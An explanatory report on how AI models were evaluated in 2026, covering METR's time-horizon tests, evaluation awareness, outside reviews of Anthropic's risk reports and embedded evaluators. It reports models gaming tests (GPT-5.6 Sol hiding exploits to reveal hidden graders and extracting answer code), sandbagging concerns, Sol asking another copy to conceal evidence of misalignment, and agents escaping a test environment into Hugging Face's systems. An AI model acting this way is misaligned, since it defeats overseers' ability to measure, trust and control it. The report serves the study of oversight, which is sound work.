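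*SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots in simulation, gives some idea of how large the error could be. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it voiced suspicion of a test in its reasoning, and in 39% of the rest. If suspicion caused the whole difference, a test in which the model was suspicious in a fifth of episodes would show a rate of 36%, compared with 39% in real use. If the model were suspicious in every episode, the test would show 24%. But suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the episodes that aroused it may have differed in other ways. Suspicion also did not always lead to caution. In one episode, a model suspected a simulated test and considered refusing, then guessed that the evaluators wanted it to pour a liquid and poured it.

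In tests of behaviour, a model that knows it is being tested often looks safer than it is, but evaluators have no standard way to correct for this. A model can also behave worse in a test if it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In tests of ability, the main worry is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by letting it understand that high scores might lead its developer to remove abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly. But Apollo found at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples. A model that suspects such a test has a reason to answer correctly, even if it would underperform when the threat was real. *The Evaluation Differential* raises a similar doubt about a training method that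 reduced models' covert misbehaviour. The training also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended mainly on how METR scored cheating. METR ran Sol on its standard suite of software tasks, with access that included the model's raw reasoning. METR (2026) had enlarged that suite in January to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person at least eight hours.

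The suite measures a model's "time horizon". METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying people to do it. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. A horizon of ten hours means the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert ten hours, however long the model takes.

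METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected cheating in Sol more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR reported three estimates.

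| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model, and few tasks remained to constrain the curve. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

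The lowest estimate may be too low, because METR's method gives a model zero when it cheats. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* points out that a model sometimes cheats on a task it could have solved honestly. The highest estimate is harder to defend as a measure of software skill, since reading the answer shows little about whether a model could have worked it out. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) also cautioned that the test did not show Sol could reliably do 270 hours of human work. But getting around the intended rules takes skill too, and a safety evaluator should record it, not just score it as a failure.

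An earlier model, GPT-5.4, had the same problem as Sol. METR's estimate for it fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers disqualified the successes that came from cheating. Any cheating the reviewers miss counts as success and inflates the estimate. The amount of cheating can also change with the wording of the instructions, so two careful evaluators could get different results from the same model.

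METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI, so the conclusion depends less on METR's own measurement than a reader might expect from an independent evaluation.

METR focused on Sol's abilities and did not try to establish whether it was aligned. It learned of some bad behaviour, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found this partly reassuring because if OpenAI could catch fairly open misbehaviour, it would probably also notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. But on this reasoning, a cleaner record for the next model could mean that it hides misbehaviour better, which a test before release cannot rule out. METR added that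 the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

### Tests that strong models have outgrown

METR would have had difficulty measuring Sol with its task suite even if Sol had not cheated. METR says that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because the suite has too few long tasks. The problem began earlier in the year with Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributed this to a nearly saturated benchmark, one on which the best models complete almost every task.

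Many tests are saturated, meaning that models score close to the maximum. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. Near the maximum, a large gain in ability barely changes the score, so saturated tests understate how far a new model has advanced. They also lose most of their value for safety claims, because a developer can use a test to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability only while the model still fails it.

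Harder tests are slow and expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each to METR's suite. Having two people attempt each one would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost over $1 million, before counting the work of designing the tasks.

The human times also introduce errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for people who failed a task and for other uncertainty in the human times. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were less stable, and an error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks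 are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's suite is better for tracking the trend in AI than for deciding whether one new model has crossed a threshold.

METR updated its measurements in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

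Judgement is also hard to test quickly. A computer can check whether a program runs, but it can't easily check whether someone has chosen a good research direction, which may take months to become clear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks METR used to test judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tasks are closer to what a research lab needs from its staff, but they are hard to fit into a short test before release because human graders are slower than a computer and may disagree.

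### What more time would cure

OpenAI's playbook asks evaluators to state which of three claims a test supports, because each needs a different setup. To show what a model can do at its best, they should use the strongest harness and budget a capable user might have. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and fix the harnesses in advance. To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest attack the relevant kind of adversary could manage. Reports should explain how the evaluators checked for cheating, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and sandbagging, and how any confirmed cases affected the score.

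This is sound advice, and METR's three figures for Sol illustrate the last point well. OpenAI has an interest here, since it also asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its own product. The request is reasonable when customers use the same tool, and it should reduce false negatives. However, the playbook recommends reporting the number of attempts but not a confidence interval, and its list of hazards omits the possibility that the tested checkpoint differs from the released model. It also does not explain how outsiders should test what a model tends to do, and evaluation awareness causes the most trouble in those tests.

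The faults differ in what would cure them.

| Fault | More time | Deeper access |
|---|---|---|
| Too few trials | Cures it for all but very rare failures | Log-probabilities can replace many repeated runs |
| Trials unlike real use | Lets evaluators try more situations | Usage records show which situations are common |
| Weak elicitation | Largely cures it | Fine-tuning can bring out suppressed abilities |
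| Wrong checkpoint | Helps only if it falls after the final version is ready | Access to successive checkpoints shows what changed |
| Evaluation awareness | Allows more realistic tests, which may not be enough | Raw reasoning shows voiced awareness; activations may show the rest |
| Cheating | Lets staff review more runs and repair tasks | Raw reasoning makes cheating easier to spot |
| Saturated tests | Helps only over months | The company's own data on real work can partly replace the test |

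More time would help most with the first and third faults. METR says a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, because the software breaks, tasks need repairs and people must review suspicious runs. An evaluator with a few days before launch has to skip some of this work, so allowing two more weeks would be an easy improvement.

Even fairly modest increases in access can help. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. For some questions, though, evaluators need to see the company as well as the model. Anthropic said METR's short test of Opus 5.5 in September was consistent with the judgement that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace of development. METR drew on internal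 data and staff interviews for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. The two findings cover different dates and measures, so the second does not prove the first wrong, but METR could hardly have reached the second by giving a model five tasks.

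More testing time would help least in judging whether a model has learned to hide its intentions. For that, an evaluator would want to know whether the company had penalised suspicious reasoning during training, which can teach a model to stop writing such reasoning down, and to see records of what the company's monitoring caught during internal use. For Sol, METR relied on what OpenAI told it about both.

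## Outside review of a company's written risk report

In an outside review of a risk report, the company sends a reviewer its written argument, including passages it will keep from the public, and the reviewer publishes an opinion on it. The process resembles peer review of a scientific paper. The reviewer can sometimes find a mistake in the company's account of its training and monitoring just by asking questions. METR published five such reviews of Anthropic's reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

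### What a reviewer does

Typically, Anthropic sends METR a draft of its risk report with proposed redactions. A small team at METR reads it, asks for further evidence and asks Anthropic's staff questions in a shared Slack channel. METR then picks out the main claims and judges whether Anthropic has given enough information about each, whether the reasoning is sound and whether METR agrees. It grades the issues it finds as minor, significant or critical. Anthropic sees a draft of the review and may revise its report in response. Anthropic also checks the review for confidential information before publication, and in at least three of the five cases it could have vetoed the review.

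METR often reviews the redactions as well. It describes what kind of information is missing and assesses whether Anthropic's stated reasons for removing it are fair and whether the public loses too much information. It also reports whether any of its disagreements with Anthropic depend on the redacted text.

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* made these questions part of a formal review process and set a 30-day target for the reviewer's public comments. The review is required only when a report covers "highly capable" models and is so heavily redacted that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Anthropic did not think Claude Opus 4.6 was close to that threshold, so the policy did not require METR's two reviews of reports on that model.

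A reviewer starts from the company's evidence and list of dangers. An outsider can instead build its own case, as METR did in its *Frontier Risk Report*. METR chose to examine the danger that AI agents used inside four companies might escape their developers' control, and it wrote the argument itself. Reviewing is less work, and it commits the company to reasoning that people can later hold it to. But a reviewer can easily miss what the company left out or did not know. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic listed real-time filters among its protections against weapons misuse, not knowing that they were off for contractors, a group that The Next Web puts at roughly 50,000 people. METR did not review that part of the report, but a reviewer who did would have read the same incomplete description.

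### A wrong answer about training

The first review covered Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means a misaligned model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for instance by undermining safety research or poisoning the training data of future models. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen and judged the risk very low but not negligible. It relied heavily on three claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

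For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team and sample data from its alignment tests. METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it needed the company to confirm. One was that training had not directly penalised the model for writing down suspicious reasoning. Such a penalty would weaken the second claim.

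Anthropic first answered that any such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It attributed the error to internal miscommunication. An outside test of the model could easily have missed this.

METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It completed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. A single interview is a weak check because the employee may know little about other teams' work, particularly when the known error came from staff not knowing what their colleagues had done.

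METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might act on misaligned aims without reasoning about them in writing, so a monitor reading its reasoning would see little sign of them. METR thought this unlikely in a model this limited. The number of issues in METR's drafts fell from 23 to 12 as Anthropic revised the report, although some of the final 12 were new. METR found the redactions small and justified on balance. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added some detail on how the two models differed from each other and from an earlier one.

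### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 review

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 came out on 11 February 2026, six days after the model's launch. It again rated the risk as very low but not negligible. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) covered it the same day. METR also received its copy that day and published its review on 12 March.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* drew on the five passages that Anthropic had redacted, another draft critique by the Stress-Testing Team, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR thought that publishing the redacted passages would not have helped the public much, though Anthropic could have released some of the information in one of them with little downside.

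METR agreed with the overall conclusion but was "uncertain" about one of the four claims supporting it: that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Those tests used artificial scenarios that the model could probably recognise, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. METR also knew of mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so they might have missed something worse too. While measuring time horizons, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

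The other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its staff, and the next review focused on that survey.

Anthropic's private answers resolved some of METR's doubts and raised others. For example, Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in an experiment that tested whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill at such tasks, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected flaws.

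Anthropic gave METR a revised report on 3 March. METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, but kept both major objections. One of the dropped issues was that Anthropic had based its argument on dangerous goals arising in reinforcement learning, when they might also come from earlier stages of training. METR published separate reviews of the February and March versions and recommended reading the February one, because it assessed the report as Anthropic originally wrote it. This was an improvement on October, when readers saw the corrected report and a count of the issues, but no review of the earlier draft.

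### The staff survey

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered four kinds of danger. METR's May review covered the section on one of them, automated research and development. A model that could do researchers' work might speed up progress in dangerous technologies, including AI itself. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other fields. It argued that Opus 4.6 was far from fully automating AI research and concluded that the risk was very low.

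Because Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought it could.

METR had already pointed out in March that the first answers were different. Three of the 16 employees had said such a replacement was likely, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But Anthropic disclosed for METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly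 answering something different" and had counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

Correcting one answer in 16 would not have changed the conclusion, and METR graded the miscount as significant, not critical. The answer options were a bigger problem, because the lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Fifteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have given the same result as 15 who put it at 0.1%, but only the second group's view would support a claim of very low risk.

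Anthropic had also followed up only with the employees whose answers implied a higher risk, so it could correct misreadings of the question that overstated the model's ability but not those that understated it. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Still, an employee may find it harder to give an alarming answer to a colleague in a direct message than on a form. The survey's wording may also have discouraged alarming answers, since the label above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that staff who had used a model only briefly could judge the upper limit of its abilities.

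Anthropic's argument had another gap that a better survey would not have fixed. Anthropic had reasoned that the risk was low if a model could not fully automate research. METR replied that progress might still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. Anthropic also had not argued explicitly that AI research would be automated before other fields, such as weapons research.

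METR expected Anthropic to disclose that one participant had not directly answered and to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements. It wrote a second version of its review assuming Anthropic would make both corrections. For future surveys, METR recommended including more participants, using neutral wording, and either adding an option below 1% or letting participants choose any percentage.

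### A true conclusion with inadequate support

Despite its objections, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from outside Anthropic's argument, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model substantially automating any dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the original report's evidence.

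Flaws in the argument matter even if one accepts its conclusion, because companies reuse their methods on stronger models. Anthropic could be right about Opus 4.6 and still have no reliable way to notice when a later model crosses the threshold. A survey that cannot distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance will give the same reassuring result until some employees think the danger is more likely than not, and even then a follow-up conversation may change their answers.

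METR's grading scale obscures this problem. An issue counts as critical only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion, so if METR believes the conclusion for other reasons, even a very weak argument from the company won't be graded critical. In the May review's summary table, the main claim has "Agree" in one column and "Significant issue(s)" in another. Someone reading only the table would not learn that METR found the company's evidence inadequate. METR did explain in the text that, without outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information and graded some issues critical if Anthropic had not supplied enough. A separate grade for whether the company's evidence is sufficient by itself would show this in the table.

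The May review also depended on METR's own test results. A reviewer with only Anthropic's documents would have had to reject the conclusion, withhold judgement or trust the company.

### Relying on uneventful public use

METR wrote in its March review that it would have been less confident about the sabotage risk if Opus 4.6 had not already been publicly available for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities. The model had been out for five weeks when that review appeared, and for three months when the May review did.

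None of this evidence existed when Anthropic decided to launch the model. A reviewer who had to give an opinion on launch day would have been less confident about sabotage and might well have rejected the case on automated research. METR's agreement in May therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had enough evidence in February. A reviewer who waits gets a better answer, but the public is exposed to the risk in the meantime.

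A few months without reported problems is stronger evidence against some dangers than others. Many people would like to automate research and would have reason to announce it if they succeeded, so the lack of such reports is fairly good evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do it, at least with the methods people tried. A lack of reported sabotage is weaker evidence, because a capable model would try to conceal it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could in principle do nothing noticeable for many months to avoid being caught. It considered this very unlikely in current models, partly because it would expect some warning from earlier, clumsier failures.

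This evidence is also unavailable for models that the public never uses. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an internal system, "Model 2", which The Next Web says the company does not plan to release. A reviewer of such a model would have to rely mostly on the company's own monitoring.

### Public and private wording in August

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. METR reviewed two of its sections separately. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, and its feedback did not change the conclusions.

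The section on automated research received much closer scrutiny because METR reviewed it during an eleven-week assessment inside the company. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public account of AI's effect on its research with the private version.

| Version | How much AI had sped up Anthropic's research |
|---|---|
| Public | Significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
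| Private | Central estimate just below 2, and more likely too high than too low; but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |

METR used figures in the private version of the report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The two versions do not strictly contradict each other, since a company can believe a figure is probably below 2 and still think it might be higher. But they express very different degrees of confidence. Suppose the central estimate was 1.97, with a symmetrical error and a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true figure exceeded 2 would be 46%. Anthropic's view that its estimate was more likely too high would reduce that chance, though evidently not enough to make it implausible. Readers of the public version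 could not tell how close the judgement was. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported only that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

The number 2 is also a threshold in Anthropic's policy. In the February version, a doubling of the pace of AI progress makes a model "highly capable", and a heavily redacted report on such a model must have a full outside review. When a model is close to the threshold, Anthropic's judgement could therefore help determine whether outsiders had to check that judgement. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could also have requested an outside review of the August report, but it had not done so when Mowshowitz commented on the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

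METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading METR's wider assessment and Anthropic's policy, Cotra went further, and Mowshowitz quotes her as saying it looked to her as if the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed.

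Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the exact speed-up was hard to measure, according to Brinsa. By then, any correction to the August wording would have come too late to affect decisions about the July models. Anthropic had since launched Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and released Fable 5.2 four days after the review.

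### How long the reviews took

The times to first check in the table are for reviews that used non-public evidence. Commentary based on the public text came sooner. For example, the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) appeared the day after the 186-page report it discussed.

| Report | Published | METR's review | Time to first check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | 28 October 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 0 days |
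| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 29 days |
| February risk report, automated research | Late February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | About 10 weeks |
| August risk report, misalignment | 14 August 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 67 days |
| August risk report, automated research | 14 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 83 days |

The zero for the pilot understates the delay, because Anthropic held its report back until METR had finished its review, which took ten weeks. Opus 4 had been on sale since May, and someone who wanted to know in June whether it was safe would have waited about five months.

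Only the March review met the 30-day target in Anthropic's policy. Exchanging drafts took up much of the time in the spring reviews. METR had a draft on Opus 4.6 after 14 days, and Anthropic's revisions and the final checks took another 15. For the May review, METR received the supporting evidence on 6 March and sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, but the public could not read them until 44 days later.

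METR could publish such a list immediately and mark it as provisional, since some of the objections would turn out to be mistaken. In the March review, METR withdrew one after Anthropic explained that its models generally reason openly about cheating in a test with impossible tasks, and another after Anthropic explained why Opus 4.6 refused less safety research than earlier models. But the objection about the 50% option needed no further answer from Anthropic, and outsiders could have read it in March, before the company announced Mythos Preview.

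## Evaluators who work inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "embedded evaluators" for independent evaluators who have employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. They can look for information themselves, whereas a reviewer of a written report depends on what the company wrote down and what its staff think to mention. Inspectors already work on site in banks, nuclear power stations and meat plants. AI companies first tried embedding evaluators in 2026.

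### What embedding adds to outside testing

An evaluator who tests a model through an API learns how it behaves in the evaluator's own setup. But when a company's staff use a model before its launch, the danger also depends on what the company lets the model access, whether monitoring covers everything it does, and who reads the alerts. Apollo Research gives the example of a misaligned model that starts running inside the company without permission, or tries to sabotage its successor, long before release. An evaluator with access to the live systems can check the company's precautions directly, and might also have noticed that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for contractors.

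Embedded evaluators can also investigate incidents inside the company. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Working inside the company therefore doesn't guarantee useful access, and six days is very little time to investigate an incident of that size.

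Company staff can explain what documents leave out, and an evaluator who works near them can follow up an unexpected result without sending a formal request. An embedded evaluator can also start before anyone has set a launch date. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators observing models during training and following decisions about how to build and deploy them. Apollo declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6 because it needed more time to develop experiments. It might have had that time if its staff had followed the model through training.

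The company takes on more risk too. Evaluators on site may come across trade secrets unrelated to their work, or discover misconduct that exposes the company to lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them physically apart from unrelated operations, limiting what they take off site, and barring them for a time from joining a competitor. But the company can control sensitive material more tightly in its own building than on an evaluator's computers, so it may be willing to show more.

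### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to give independent evaluators employee-level access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which Charnock and colleagues distinguish from a commitment. Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but this promise is weaker because a company could keep it without letting anyone into its offices.

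Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. In the announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

On 15 October, Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Five days after the announcement, METR published its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues had written the review under the old terms, which included a veto. Without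 a veto, a company may still be able to remove passages, and removing enough of them can leave a report with little more than its conclusions.

OpenAI began by publishing principles in a document of 22 September by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Ahmad defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that can be tested against evidence, and says each claim should state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing the risks of some activity adequately. OpenAI wants assessors to examine its safety cases for training, evaluation, internal use and release. They would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception.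 OpenAI also wants to have time to fix problems before assessors publish them and to be able to request redactions.

The definition of a claim is good because it would rule out a bare assurance that risk is "low". The request for time to fix problems is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit. It is harder to justify when the finding is that a safety case was wrong, because nobody can exploit that finding and customers might want to know about it at once.

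### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run yet, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and will set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by unintended means). The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies models' internal workings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to technical help than to a public check.

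These assessors get "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but praised the choice of assessors and thought the pilots plausibly satisfied the White House Accord. He worried that OpenAI had mentioned the Accord but not Altman's stronger pledge.

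Apollo's terms bar it from publishing information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule has some merit, because employees can be wrong about their own company, as Anthropic's first answer to METR about training penalties showed, and a formal statement makes the company responsible for its accuracy. But candid conversation is one of the main things evaluators gain by working on site, and the rule lets OpenAI decide whether much of it reaches the public. For example, if an employee describes a bad decision that nobody wrote down, Apollo probably can't publish that account without OpenAI's agreement.

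Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Apollo also describes the arrangement modestly, as a pilot "towards" embedded evaluation with "scoped rules of access".

### How much AI has sped up Anthropic's research

METR's study of research at Anthropic began a month before the pledges, so it predates the October terms. It examined how much AI was accelerating AI research and development at the company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 28 person-weeks, during which they interviewed about 15 employees.

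Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from several stages of training, figures for training compute and headcount, its own analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. METR got more access than it expected, as Brinsa notes, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. It checked the company's records rather than running its own tests, so any error in the records could have carried over into its results.

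Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR's main measurement compared how fast Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, rose before and after October 2025. For example, if the score had been rising by 10 points a year, an acceleration of 1.9 would mean that it now rose by 19 points a year.

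| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative benchmark analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval is more reassuring than it should be because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks was distributed, and most alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At the low end, 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

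METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Benchmarks may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR did not determine which was right.

The unreleased models mattered mainly because they made a lasting change in pace more plausible. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one large jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. The newer internal models also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz. That difference is well within the margin of error. METR dated each internal model by when it became available to most employees, and no outsider could have reconstructed those dates.

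Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the benchmark results may not apply to more complex work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted the qualification "well-specified tasks" when it summarised the result as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

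### What caused the speed-up

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but was much less sure what did. It judged that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. If the causes add up and the pace has doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. But the 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share.

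The interviews show why the causes are hard to separate. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Both could be right, since new staff also use AI and may be running the extra experiments.

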